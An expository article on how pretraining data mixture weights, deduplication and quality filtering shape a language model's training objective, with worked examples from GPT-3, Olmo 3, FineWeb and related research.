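# Pretraining data mixture weights as an undisclosed part of a language model's objective

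## What is a pretraining mixture, and how does it enter the loss?

A pretraining mixture is the combination of text that a large language model learns from, with a set share for each kind of text, such as web pages, computer code, books, encyclopedias and scientific papers. Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. The shorter stages that then turn the model into an assistant are called post-training. Developers usually describe the pretraining objective, the quantity that training minimizes, as "next-token cross-entropy". That phrase specifies the penalty for a bad prediction on a given piece of text, but not how much each kind of text counts towards the total. The shares in the mixture, called mixture weights, determine how much each kind counts.

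### The loss on one piece of text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook, illustrate this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The cross-entropy loss at this position is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really comes next:

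if the text continues with "all", the loss is −ln 0.44 ≈ 0.82; if it continues with "that", −ln 0.08 ≈ 2.53.

The loss is zero when the model gives the right token a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Training computes this loss at every position in a batch of text, averages the results, and slightly adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers inside the network, written θ) in the direction that lowers the average.

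For a whole text x of |x| tokens, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Data Mixture for Large Language Models*, write the loss as the average over its tokens:

ℓ(x; θ) = −(1/|x|) · Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ)

The formula applies the same calculation to an encyclopedia article and a page of advertising, and it doesn't determine how often either appears in training.

### Domains and their weights

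To describe what kinds of text a model trains on, and how often each appears, developers divide the text into domains. *Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026) uses "domain" for any group of data, from broad sources (text from the same place, such as code repositories) to narrow topics within one source. Developers choose how to make the division. In one set of *Olmix* experiments, the domains are 24 topics within a single web corpus. In another, the list of domains changes five times and ends at 64.

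Suppose there are K domains. The mixture weights are K numbers w₁, …, w_K, none of them negative, which sum to one. In a training run of R tokens, wₖ · R of them come from domain k. The loss over the whole run is then

L(θ; w) = Σₖ wₖ · Eₖ[ℓ(x; θ)]

where Eₖ means the average over texts in domain k. Yuan, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting*, state the training objective in this form, and other work on mixtures uses the same expression with different letters. The weights look like multipliers here, but in an ordinary run nobody multiplies anything. The training program simply draws a fraction wₖ of its text from domain k, and the expected loss comes out the same.

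"Cross-entropy" specifies ℓ in this formula but not w. The choice of w matters when a model has to trade one domain against another. In an invented example, parameter setting A has an average loss of 2.0 on web text and 1.0 on code, while setting B has 1.9 on web text and 1.3 on code. With weights of 90% web and 10% code, A scores 1.90 and B scores 1.84, so training should favour B. With 60% web and 40% code, A scores 1.60 and B scores 1.66, so training should favour A. The two settings tie at 25% code. The two weightings therefore favour different models, even though both runs minimise next-token cross-entropy on the same web text and code.

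*Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists proportional and uniform sampling among the common defaults for mixture weights. Proportional sampling uses the natural distribution, in which each domain's share of training equals its share of the available tokens, while uniform sampling gives every domain the same weight. Proportional weights depend heavily on what the developer collected and what survived cleaning. Deduplication, the removal of exact or near copies, can greatly shrink a domain before anyone sets a weight.

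A domain is upsampled if the mixture gives it more than its natural share. If this requires more tokens than the domain contains, the run repeats some of the domain's text. An epoch is one complete pass through that text, so an epoch count below one means that the run ended before using all of it.

A domain's weight differs from the weight of each token in it. Yuan and colleagues point out that each item in domain k carries a weight of wₖ divided by the size of the domain. A token in a small domain with a modest share can therefore count for far more than a token in a huge domain with a large share.

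### GPT-3's published mixture

GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, is a convenient example because OpenAI published its mixture in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). The mixture had five datasets: a filtered version of Common Crawl, which is a public archive of web pages; WebText2, a smaller set of pages that OpenAI gathered by following links; two collections of books; and English Wikipedia. OpenAI trained the model on 300 billion tokens. In the table below, the sizes, weights and epochs are OpenAI's. The natural share is each dataset's size divided by the total of 499 billion tokens, and the last column is the weight divided by the size, scaled so that Common Crawl equals one.

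| Dataset | Tokens available | Natural share | Weight in mixture | Epochs | Weight per token (Common Crawl = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl (filtered) | 410 billion | 82.2% | 60% | 0.44 | 1.0 |
| WebText2 | 19 billion | 3.8% | 22% | 2.9 | 7.9 |
| Books1 | 12 billion | 2.4% | 8% | 1.9 | 4.6 |
| Books2 | 55 billion | 11.0% | 8% | 0.43 | 1.0 |
| Wikipedia | 3 billion | 0.6% | 3% | 3.4 | 6.8 |

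GPT-3's training mixture gave Wikipedia a weight of 3% for 3 billion tokens, or one percentage point per billion. It gave filtered Common Crawl 60% for 410 billion tokens, or about 0.146 points per billion. A Wikipedia token therefore counted about seven times as much in the training loss as a Common Crawl token (the ratio is 6.8). Dividing the epochs instead (3.4 by 0.44) gives 7.7. The two results differ because OpenAI rounded Wikipedia's size and weight to a single digit, so the table doesn't support a more precise figure than "about seven".

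The figures have other discrepancies. The weights add up to 101% because of rounding, but rounding can't explain the numbers for WebText2. Its 22% share of 300 billion tokens is 66 billion, or about 3.5 passes through a dataset of 19 billion, while the table lists 2.9. How much WebText2 counted is therefore somewhat uncertain even from the published numbers.

OpenAI chose these weights deliberately. Its researchers sampled more often from the datasets they viewed as higher in quality and accepted a small amount of overfitting (learning the quirks of repeated text at the expense of new text). An outsider could have guessed little about the weights from the dataset names. For example, the two book collections each received 8% of the mixture, but Books2 is more than four times the size of Books1, so a token in Books1 counted 4.6 times as much as one in Books2.

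The description "next-token cross-entropy" would have fit other weights equally well. Sampling each dataset in proportion to its size would have covered 60% of every dataset and drawn 1.8 billion tokens from Wikipedia, instead of the roughly 9 billion implied by its 3% weight. Uniform sampling would have drawn 60 billion tokens from each dataset, or 20 epochs of Wikipedia.

The Allen Institute for AI chose a quite different mixture for a more recent open model. *Olmo 3* (2025) lists both the pool of text its developers assembled and the mixture they trained on. Wikipedia and its sister site Wikibooks had 3.69 billion tokens in the pool and contributed 2.51 billion to a mixture of 5.93 trillion, a weight of 0.04%. Common Crawl had 8.14 trillion tokens in the pool and 4.51 trillion in the mixture. FineMath, a collection of web pages with mathematical content, increased from 34 billion tokens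 in the pool to 152 billion in the mixture, so the average page was repeated more than four times. By the same division as before, a Wikipedia token counted only about 1.2 times as much as a Common Crawl token, and a FineMath token about eight times as much.

The comparison with GPT-3 is loose, because OpenAI's 410 billion tokens had already passed its quality filter, while the Olmo developers selected again by quality when they turned the pool into the mixture. Their Common Crawl figure therefore averages over pages they dropped and pages they repeated. Still, Olmo 3 gave mostly mathematics and code the extra emphasis that GPT-3 gave to an encyclopedia.

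Olmo 3 also had more than one mixture. After the 5.93 trillion tokens, the developers trained it on 100 billion more in a stage called midtraining, which combined their best pretraining text with large amounts of mathematics and code problems, question-and-answer pairs and examples of following instructions. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically on more specialised data, that is shorter than pretraining and longer than post-training. For a model trained this way, the single w in the formula is shorthand for several, one for each stage.

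### Two objectives, one inside the other

So far we have taken w as given, but someone has to choose it. Choosing it by minimising L over both w and θ would be a mistake, because the weights would concentrate on whichever domain is easiest to predict, and the model would learn little else. The choice therefore needs a criterion other than L.

Chen, Miao and colleagues set the problem out as two nested optimisations:

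θ(w) = the parameters that minimise L(θ; w)

w* = the weights that minimise L_val(θ(w))

The first line is the inner objective. For fixed mixture weights w, training searches for the parameters θ with the lowest mixture-weighted loss, though in practice it finds them only approximately. The second line is the outer objective, which is to choose the mixture weights whose trained model does best on some evaluation, here a validation loss L_val on held-out text. The outer objective affects the model only through w and never enters the calculation that adjusts θ. Both lines are needed whether w is truly part of the model's objective or just a setting of the training run, which is open to argument.

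The evaluation need not resemble the training text. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (Shukor, Bethune and colleagues, 2025) allows the target to be a domain that is absent from the training mixture. In the main experiments of *Olmix*, the outer objective is an average over 52 downstream tasks covering mathematics, code and common-sense questions. Each task is scored in bits per byte, which measures how improbable the correct answer is under the model, divided by the answer's length in bytes. A model can thus train on trillions of tokens of general text under weights chosen for their effect on a few dozen tests.

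Solving the outer problem exactly would require a complete training run for every candidate w, which is infeasible at full scale. Shukor and colleagues describe the usual practice as trial and error, in which developers train with several sets of weights and keep what works best. *Large Language Models* (2026), a mathematical account of how these systems work, likewise notes that developers often run training several times with different balances of text, code and mathematics to raise scores on particular benchmarks. If the GPT-3 paper's account is complete, that model's outer objective was even less formal and amounted to the researchers' view of which datasets were better.

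### What "undisclosed" means

Every training run has definite mixture weights, at least implicitly, because the program must draw each batch from some source. The weights are undisclosed if the developer has not told anyone else what they were. Textbooks give the form of the loss, but *WARP* (2026), a paper on recovering mixtures from released models, calls the weights behind most frontier models (the most capable of their time) "proprietary and opaque".

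Partial disclosure is common and easy to mistake for full disclosure. For instance, DeepSeek's model card for V4 divides the pretraining data into public internet data and licensed third-party data. These are rather broad domains, and a reader would need a weight for each to fill in the formula. To repeat the Wikipedia and Common Crawl calculation, the reader would also need the domain sizes, because at a weight of 3%, the average token in a dataset of 3 billion tokens is sampled 100 times as often as one in a dataset of 300 billion.

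## In what sense are the weights part of the objective?

People disagree about whether mixture weights are part of the function that training minimises or just a setting of the run, like the batch size. The argument that they are part of the function starts from the fact that a training program can apply the same weight in two different places.

### Sampling more often, or multiplying the loss

To make code count for more, a program can draw code more often. Or it can keep drawing code at the old rate and multiply the loss on it by a constant, called a loss weight. Let qₖ be the share of training text drawn from domain k, and mₖ the loss weight on that domain. Training moves the parameters against the gradient, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. At fixed parameters θ, the expected gradient is

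Σₖ qₖ · mₖ · Eₖ[∇ℓ(x; θ)]

where ∇ℓ is the gradient on one text. The share and the loss weight appear only as a product. Take a mixture of 90% web text and 10% code, with average gradients g_web and g_code. Doubling the loss on code gives 0.9 · g_web + 0.2 · g_code. Drawing code twice as often relative to web text gives shares of 9/11 and 2/11, and an expected gradient of (0.9 · g_web + 0.2 · g_code) / 1.1. The direction is the same, and a learning rate 10% higher makes up the difference in length.

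Most people would count a multiplier written into the loss function as part of the objective. It's hard to see why the same number should stop counting when a programmer moves it into the code that samples the training batches.

*Upsample or Upweight?* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proves the equivalence for any number of domains, and practitioners rely on it. For example, *DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023) describes an automatic method for choosing mixtures. The method trains a small model on batches drawn evenly from all domains and adjusts a loss weight for each domain. It then uses the averaged loss weights as sampling shares for a much larger model. Yuan and colleagues treat the weighted likelihood as the "estimation objective" and the mixture as a rule for drawing samples, but they show that both have the same minimiser.

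The equality holds only on average. An, Ying and Zhu (2020), in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*, describe a case where two groups should count 40% and 60% but supply 90% and 10% of the samples. Loss weights correct this by multiplying the second group's loss by six and the first's by 0.44, so training takes mostly small steps and occasionally a very large one. If both groups have gradients of equal size, the mean squared step is about 3.8 times what it would be under resampling. In a toy problem with two valleys, a reweighted run that started beside the deeper valley jumped to the shallower one within a few steps, while a resampled run stayed near the deeper one.

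Li and colleagues found a milder version of this in translation models. Upsampling the scarcer language pair, rather than multiplying its loss, lowered the variation between batches and sped up learning, but raised the risk of overfitting. Given enough training, both methods reached the same validation loss. The choice between them therefore affects how fast a run reaches a minimum, and sometimes which minimum it reaches, but both descend the same function. To find out whether exposure or loss weight causes an effect, researchers have to vary the two separately.

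### The weights as a prior over domains

An idealised model, which can assign any probabilities after every context and train for as long as it needs, minimises its loss by matching its predictions in each context to the frequencies in the training mixture. For example, if "yes" follows a certain context 74% of the time and the model gives it probability q, the expected loss is −0.74 · ln q − 0.26 · ln(1 − q), which is lowest at q = 0.74.

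Those frequencies depend on the mixture. Write pₖ(context) for the probability of the context in domain k, and pₖ(next | context) for the probability of the next token after it in that domain. The ideal prediction is then

p_w(next | context) = Σₖ P_w(k | context) · pₖ(next | context)

P_w(k | context) = wₖ · pₖ(context) / Σⱼ wⱼ · pⱼ(context)

*Optimizing Pre-Training Data Mixtures with Mixtures of Data Expert Models* (Belenki, Agarwal et al., 2025) proves that the ideal model averages the domains' own predictions, weighting each domain by the probability that the text comes from it. Before any of the text is read, these probabilities equal the mixture weights, which act as a prior. The context then updates them by Bayes' rule.

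Suppose "yes" follows a certain context 90% of the time in domain A and 10% of the time in domain B. If the context is equally common in both domains, weights of 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B give "yes" a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, while equal weights give 0.50. If the context is 100 times as likely in B as in A, the odds that it came from A under the first weighting fall from 4 to 1 in favour to 25 to 1 against, and the two weightings give "yes" similar probabilities, about 0.13 and 0.11.

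| How many times likelier the context is in B | "Yes" with weights 0.8/0.2 | "Yes" with weights 0.5/0.5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 0.103 | 0.101 | 0.002 |

For this ideal model, the weights matter most when the context leaves the source ambiguous. Their influence can fade quickly as the context grows, because evidence multiplies from token to token. GPT-3's mixture gave filtered Common Crawl 20 times the weight of Wikipedia, and Olmo 3's gave Common Crawl about 1,800 times the weight of its Wikipedia domain. If each token of a passage were 1.5 times as likely in Wikipedia as in Common Crawl (an invented figure), 8 tokens would be enough to overturn GPT-3's odds and 19 to overturn Olmo 3's. A 90-fold difference in relative weight therefore requires only about 11 more tokens. The weights can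 still matter after a short, plain question, because people ask the same thing in forums, exam papers and encyclopedias, and the wording may not show which kind of answer should follow.

No amount of evidence can offset a weight of exactly zero, because a domain with a prior probability of zero stays at zero. *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (2023) treats a prompt as reweighting a prior over tasks, and it has to assume that every task starts with a positive probability.

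### Do trained models behave this way?

In *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) studied data mixtures in a small controlled setting. They trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on sequences of numbers instead of text. Each sequence listed inputs and outputs of a hidden function with 20 inputs. The function was either "dense", using all 20 inputs, or "sparse", using only two. The mixture weight w set how often the function was dense.

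Models trained with different values of w did nearly as well on each family as a model trained on that family alone, and the small gaps shrank as the prompt supplied more examples. Models trained at the extremes of w, with one family left out, did badly on the missing family. On functions that used about four inputs, which fit neither family well, the predictions of the model trained on an even mixture fell between those of the two models trained on a single family. These results roughly match what the formula predicts. However, the models had only 9.5 million parameters, and two cleanly defined families are much easier to tell apart than the sources of real text.

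*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) is the usual starting point for the idea that a prompt to a language model works by updating a prior from pretraining. It assumes that the model fits its pretraining distribution exactly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, makes the more careful claim that a model learns an approximation to the posterior without computing one explicitly, and that this approximation carries over whatever assumptions the pretraining mixture encodes.

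Experiments that give the model the source of each text during training provide some indirect evidence. A source label would add very little if ordinary text always revealed where it came from. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports that putting each page's web address in front of its text, and dropping the addresses near the end of training, sped up pretraining by as much as 33%. The researchers have no mechanistic explanation for the gain, so it may have little to do with ambiguity about the source. But in experiments with artificial languages, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, found that source labels in training helped when the later prompt was long enough to reveal the source and hurt when it wasn't, as one would expect if ambiguity did matter. On real web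 text, *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports that training with web addresses improved results when the prompt contained five worked examples, but not when it contained none.

The prior can matter even when a model has plenty of context. *DEMix Layers* (2021) describes a language model that has a separate component for each domain and applies Bayes' rule to the text so far to set how much it relies on each component. The researchers tried several priors, and the one they estimated on a small sample of the target text worked best.

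### Why the weights matter more in real training

Real models have limited capacity, and the mixture weights can affect their answers even when the context makes the domain clear. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed web pages with invented biographies of 320,000 people and then asked the model for facts such as a person's birthplace. The prompt names the person, which identifies the domain, so an ideal model would answer correctly at any positive weight on the biographies.

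A model with 70 million parameters got almost nothing right when biographies made up between 10% and 25% of its training text. Its accuracy began to climb steadily only above 30%. At a weight of 20%, accuracy was still near zero after training was extended 16-fold and the model had seen each biography about 3,000 times.

Gu and colleagues explain this as a knapsack problem, in which a model divides limited capacity between biographies and web text. Using capacity to store biographies lowers the total loss in proportion to how often biographies appear in training, and the same is true of web text. A model that minimises the total loss puts its capacity wherever the reduction is greatest. The biographies are all equally valuable, so the model stops storing them more or less all at once when their weight falls below a threshold, which is lower for larger models.

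I wouldn't use the 30% figure as a guide to real mixtures, and Gu and colleagues don't offer it as one. Random birthplaces share no structure with the rest of the text, whereas an encyclopedia overlaps heavily with the web. Still, the researchers found similar thresholds in models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, and for a simple mathematical skill, calculating the slope of a line.

Limited training time has a similar effect. At biography weights above 40%, the number of steps the small model needed to reach a given accuracy was inversely proportional to the weight, as would be expected if it simply needed a fixed amount of exposure to the biographies. Below 40%, the number of steps rose much faster as the weight fell. At 25%, the model needed more than 2.9 times as many steps as predicted by a power law fitted to the higher weights.

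Training on one domain can also improve or worsen a model's predictions in another. Xie and colleagues trained two 8-billion-parameter models on the Pile, a public collection of 22 domains, one with the default weights and one with weights from DoReMi. DoReMi lowered the weights of 13 domains, some of them drastically (scientific papers from arXiv went from 10.5% to 0.4%), and raised the weight of one set of web pages from 11% to 61%. The model trained with the DoReMi weights still predicted held-out text better in all 22 domains.

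That result is hard to explain if the weights only trade off one domain against another. If the first model had minimised its weighted loss, no other parameters could have given a lower loss on every domain, because the weighted sum would then have been lower too. So, leaving aside differences between training text and held-out text, the first model can't have reached its minimum. The new weights partly helped by speeding up training on every domain, much as a good learning rate does. Xie and colleagues hypothesise that very easy and very unpredictable domains need few samples, and that extra samples from the domains in between help with the rest.

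A smaller complication is how the loss is averaged within a domain. The formula for a single text divides its loss by its length, which would give every text in a domain equal weight. Training programs typically average over all the tokens in a batch, and DoReMi likewise divides a domain's loss by the domain's total number of tokens. Suppose a domain consists of one court opinion of 10,000 tokens and a hundred forum posts of 100 tokens each. The opinion has about 1% of the domain's weight if each text counts equally and half if each token does, though the weights of the domains can be identical in both cases. The shares also depend on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, since one tokenizer may split the same page of code into more tokens than another.

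### The case that the mixture is only data

On one established view, the weights are not part of the objective. Vapnik's *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, an early statement of statistical learning theory, defines the quantity to be minimised as the loss averaged over a probability distribution of examples. The distribution is therefore in the formula, but Vapnik describes it as "fixed but unknown", a feature of the world that the learner has to estimate. On this view, the designer chooses the loss function, which is the objective proper, and the data are evidence. A good enough model will learn what text is likely to follow a given context in every domain, so how often each domain appeared shouldn't matter much.

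Theorems support this for what statisticians call "covariate shift", where the mix of inputs changes between training and use but the right answer to each input stays the same. Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023), in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, review results showing that if the model can represent the true relation, training still finds it without correcting for the shift. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves that, in such cases, plain training uses data more efficiently than reweighted training.

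The mixture formula gives the same result. If every domain gives the same probabilities for the next token after some context, the weights cancel, because the updated probabilities of the domains sum to one. But domains often give different probabilities, as A and B did for "yes", and then the correct prediction depends on the domain. Adding the source to the context would restore the theorem's condition, but most prompts don't include one.

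A real model also cannot represent every relation exactly. For a flexible family of statistical models, Gogolashvili and colleagues prove that when the model cannot represent the truth, the solution depends on the weights, however much data there is. They add that greater capacity brings a model closer to being able to represent the truth. This is consistent with the lower thresholds that Gu and colleagues found in larger models. The opposing view should therefore become more accurate as models grow, at least for contexts that make their source clear.

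I think experiments with image and text classifiers carry over less well to language models, although they look like stronger evidence against the weights. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) found that loss weights affected a deep network early in training but had less and less effect as training continued, provided that the network could separate the training examples perfectly. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) offer a theory of why in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) attributes the decline to losses such as cross-entropy, which shrink exponentially as a classifier becomes more confident, and shows that weights keep their influence under losses that shrink more slowly.

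A classifier that gets every example right can push its loss towards zero on all of them at once, without trading off one example against another. Ordinary pretraining doesn't reach that point, because the same words can continue in many ways and no model can predict the next one with certainty. The nearest equivalent would be a small domain repeated until the model has memorized it.

The claim that a good enough model learns its data also supports counting the mixture weights as part of the objective. *The “it” in AI models is the dataset* (jbetker, 2023), a blog post by an OpenAI employee, argues from experience of many training runs that sufficiently large models trained for long enough on the same dataset converge to the same result, whatever their architecture. This is an informal observation, and its concrete examples are image generators. If it is right, saying what a model has learned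 means saying which distribution it has learned, and the mixture weights help define that distribution.

A better objection is that this argument implies too much. If domain weights belong to the objective, so does the weight of every document, and the objective then includes the entire dataset. This is true in the strict mathematical sense, and the domain weights are a convenient summary of billions of document weights.

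Whether the word "objective" should cover the mixture weights as well as the loss function is partly a matter of taste. Researchers who study whether AI systems pursue what their developers intend sometimes draw a similar line. A reply in the discussion *Is “outer alignment” meant to be applicable in the general case?* groups the loss function with the training environment, separately from the architecture and optimisation procedure. Someone who prefers to call only the loss function the objective can do so, but must then accept that two runs with the same objective, the same architecture and unlimited training can still give "yes" different probabilities, such as 0.74 and 0.50.

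## How do filtering, deduplication and repetition change the weights?

GPT-3's mixture table gives filtered Common Crawl a single weight of 60%. How much any one web page counted within that 60% depended on how many copies of it the crawl contained, how many of those OpenAI removed, and whether the page passed the quality filter. Filtering and deduplication therefore change how often a text enters the loss, though developers rarely describe them as weighting.

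### Copies count as weight

If a page occurs n times in a corpus and training draws from the corpus at random, the page gets n times the weight of a page that occurs once. *LLM360 K2* (2025), a report on an open 65-billion-parameter model, calls crawled text "naturally upsampled" for several reasons, only some of which relate to quality. Templates and boilerplate can appear millions of times, people repost well-regarded articles on other sites, and Common Crawl collects the same page again on later visits.

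In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) found an extreme case in C4, a cleaned corpus drawn from Common Crawl. One 61-word promotional sentence about wedding designs occurred 61,036 times, or about 3.7 million words of training text. C4's creators had already removed repeated paragraphs, so nobody intended the sentence to have that weight.

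### How developers find the copies

The simplest kind of exact deduplication computes a short number, called a hash, from each document's text and keeps only the first document with each hash. *K2-V2* (2025), a report on an open model, describes a first pass of this kind that cut 48.8 billion documents to 40.2 billion. The method misses copies with any change to the text, even a different date.

Lee and colleagues removed repeated passages of at least 50 tokens. Their program joins all the documents into one long sequence and sorts the positions in it alphabetically by the text that follows each one. Copies of a passage end up next to each other in the sorted list, so one scan finds every repeat. The repeated passages made up 7% of the tokens in C4 and 19% in RealNews, a corpus of news articles.

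Fuzzy deduplication looks for documents that are nearly the same. The usual method is MinHash, and *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), which documents a public web corpus of 15 trillion tokens, gives its settings:

1. The program cuts each page into overlapping sequences of five words.
2. It applies 112 hash functions to these sequences and keeps the smallest value that each function produces. The more sequences two pages share, the more of these values agree.
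3. It divides the 112 values into 14 groups of eight and treats two pages as duplicates if all eight values match in any group.
4. It links the matches into clusters, so that if A matches B and B matches C, all three belong together, and keeps one page from each cluster at random.

The similarity s of two pages is the number of sequences they share divided by the number of different sequences in the two together. The program matches the pages with probability 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴, which is about 5% at a similarity of 0.5, 77% at 0.75 and more than 99.9% at 0.9. There is therefore no sharp boundary for what counts as a duplicate, and a developer who changes the group size changes the weights.

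The number of duplicates removed also depends on how much of the corpus is searched at once. Large corpora are often split into parts, called shards, and deduplicated one shard at a time, which leaves copies in different shards untouched. *DataComp-LM* (2024) reports that searching across the whole of one such corpus, already deduplicated in 16 shards, would have removed another 45% of its documents. An outsider who knows only that a corpus was deduplicated therefore can't tell how many copies of each page remain.

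### Is it best to remove every copy?

Early studies suggested that deduplicating the training data reduces memorisation. Lee and colleagues trained 1.5-billion-parameter models and found that over 1% of the tokens the models generated without a prompt belonged to passages copied from the training data. Training on deduplicated data cut that rate tenfold, and the resulting models predicted held-out text at least as well. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) examined the same models and found that exact deduplication lowered the memorised share from 3.6% to 1.2% among sequences repeated fewer than 35 times in the original data.

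The FineWeb researchers expected similar benefits when they deduplicated 96 Common Crawl snapshots, each a separate crawl of the web. They worked backwards from the newest snapshot and removed any page that resembled one they had already kept. This cut the data from about 36 trillion tokens to 4 trillion, but a model trained on a sample of the remaining data did little better than one trained on data that had not been deduplicated.

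To find out why, the researchers examined a 2013 snapshot, where deduplication had removed about 460 billion tokens and kept 31 billion. They trained one model on the kept text and another on the removed text, after removing duplicates within the removed text. The model trained on the removed text did better. The kept pages contained more advertisements, keyword lists and badly formatted text. The researchers had deduplicated from the newest snapshot to the oldest, so an old page could survive only if no later snapshot contained anything similar. Pages worth keeping online tend to reappear in later snapshots, so their older copies tended to be removed.

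Deduplicating each snapshot separately left 20 trillion tokens and gave better benchmark scores than global deduplication. This choice affects the weights because a page that appears in all 96 snapshots can keep 96 copies when each snapshot is deduplicated separately, but only one under global deduplication. The researchers suggest that most of the benefit of deduplication comes from removing clusters of hundreds of thousands of copies, and that removing clusters of fewer than about 100 can do harm.

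The result doesn't carry over to every corpus. *Primus* (2025) describes a cybersecurity collection selected from FineWeb. Deduplication reduced a high-scoring subset of it from 1.21 billion tokens to 0.23 billion. The researchers continued training one copy of an existing model on the deduplicated subset and another on an equally large sample that still had its duplicates. The copy trained on deduplicated text scored clearly better on cybersecurity questions. In such a small sample, duplicates take up space that different pages could have filled. This is much less of a problem in a run that samples 350 billion tokens from 20 trillion.

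### Putting some of the weight back

When a document appears n times in the raw data, many developers now count it more than once but fewer than n times. According to the *xGen-small Technical Report* (2025), many pipelines deliberately remove only some of the duplicates, which leaves widely copied documents with some extra weight. Other pipelines remove all the duplicates they can find, record how many there were, and then assign a weight.

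K2-V2's developers gave a web page a weight of 3 if it had two to five duplicates, 5 if it had up to 100, 8 if it had up to 1,000 and 10 beyond that. They chose these numbers by judgement and small experiments. Unusually, their published mixture table splits the web data by duplicate count, so readers can see the weighting. The best-rated web pages made up 27.2% of the mixture, and pages that occurred only once supplied 5.7 of those percentage points.

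*FineWeb2* (2025), which extends FineWeb to over 1,000 languages, criticizes this scheme for giving the most weight to the most heavily copied pages, which are often poor. Its researchers measured how many pages their quality filters rejected at each duplicate count. In French and most other languages they checked, the filters rejected an above-average share of pages that occurred once and of pages with very many copies. They gave pages a weight of 10 at the duplicate count with the lowest rejection rate, 1 at any count with an above-average rate, and intermediate weights at the rest. This generally improved benchmark scores, even in languages where deduplication alone had done little.

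*Baichuan-M1* (2025), a report on a medical language model, likewise found that deduplication followed by upsampling according to duplicate count worked better than deduplication alone. The model's developers allowed at most ten repetitions. *SoftDedup* (2024) instead keeps common text but samples it less often.

The evidence favours a weight that rises as a document's number of copies grows to a moderate level, then levels off or falls, although the best curve seems to differ between corpora. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a European Portuguese collection, stores weights based on duplicate counts alongside its documents and lets users decide whether to apply them, so two developers could name this corpus as their source and still train with different weights.

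### A quality filter contains a mixture

A filter makes a yes-or-no decision about each page, but it also reweights every domain whose pages pass at an unusual rate. If domain k has a share wₖ before filtering and a fraction aₖ of its tokens pass, its share afterwards is

wₖ′ = wₖ · aₖ / Σⱼ wⱼ · aⱼ

Even crude filtering rules change the weights. FineWeb uses a rule from C4 that drops any page containing a curly bracket. The rule removed only 2.8% of all tokens, but it must have removed a far larger share of the tokens on pages with code, because many programming languages use curly brackets constantly.

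Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, measured the effect for two filters that score pages with a trained classifier. FineWeb-Edu scores pages for educational value, and DCLM-fasttext scores them for resemblance to a reference set made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4, an OpenAI model. The researchers sorted a web corpus of 200 billion tokens into 24 topics and, separately, 24 formats. For each filter, they kept the 30 billion tokens with the highest scores. Some of the resulting shares were:

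| Topic or format | Before filtering | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM-fasttext |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | 4.1% | 15.8% | 8.4% |
| History | 2.3% | 9.0% | 3.2% |
| Entertainment | 8.1% | 1.6% | 8.8% |
| Knowledge articles | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% |
| Comment sections | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| Product pages | 11.5% | 4.1% | 2.8% |

Each filter kept about 15% of the corpus, so the table implies that FineWeb-Edu's filter kept about 58% of the science and technology text and 3% of the entertainment text. Part of this difference came from the prompt given to the language model that scored sample pages for training FineWeb-Edu's classifier. The FineWeb researchers told that model to focus on school-level knowledge so that it wouldn't favour highly technical pages such as research paper abstracts.

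Wettig and colleagues then tested how much of each filter's benefit came from these shares alone. They kept the filter's proportions of topics and formats but chose pages at random within each combination, then trained models with about a billion parameters on the result. Without either filter, the average score on nine benchmarks was 51.6%. FineWeb-Edu raised it to 54.2%, and its proportions alone raised it to 53.8%, which is 84% of the gain. DCLM-fasttext raised it to 55.1%, but its proportions alone raised it only to 52.8%, which is 35% of the gain. Most of DCLM-fasttext's benefit apparently came from which pages it selected within each topic and format.

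The 84% is a rough figure, because FineWeb-Edu's whole gain was 2.6 points, and a half-point change in the score for the proportions alone would move the 84% by 19 percentage points. It also covers only benchmark scores. On held-out text from the original corpus, perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) was 12.1 for the unfiltered model, 12.9 for the model trained on the filter's proportions alone, and 14.7 for the FineWeb-Edu model. The choice of pages within each domain therefore changed the model considerably, even though it added little to the benchmark average.

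The proportions produced by the filter were also not the best available. The average score rose to 56.2% when Wettig and colleagues set the shares of topics and formats to suit two of the benchmarks and used FineWeb-Edu only to choose pages within each topic and format.

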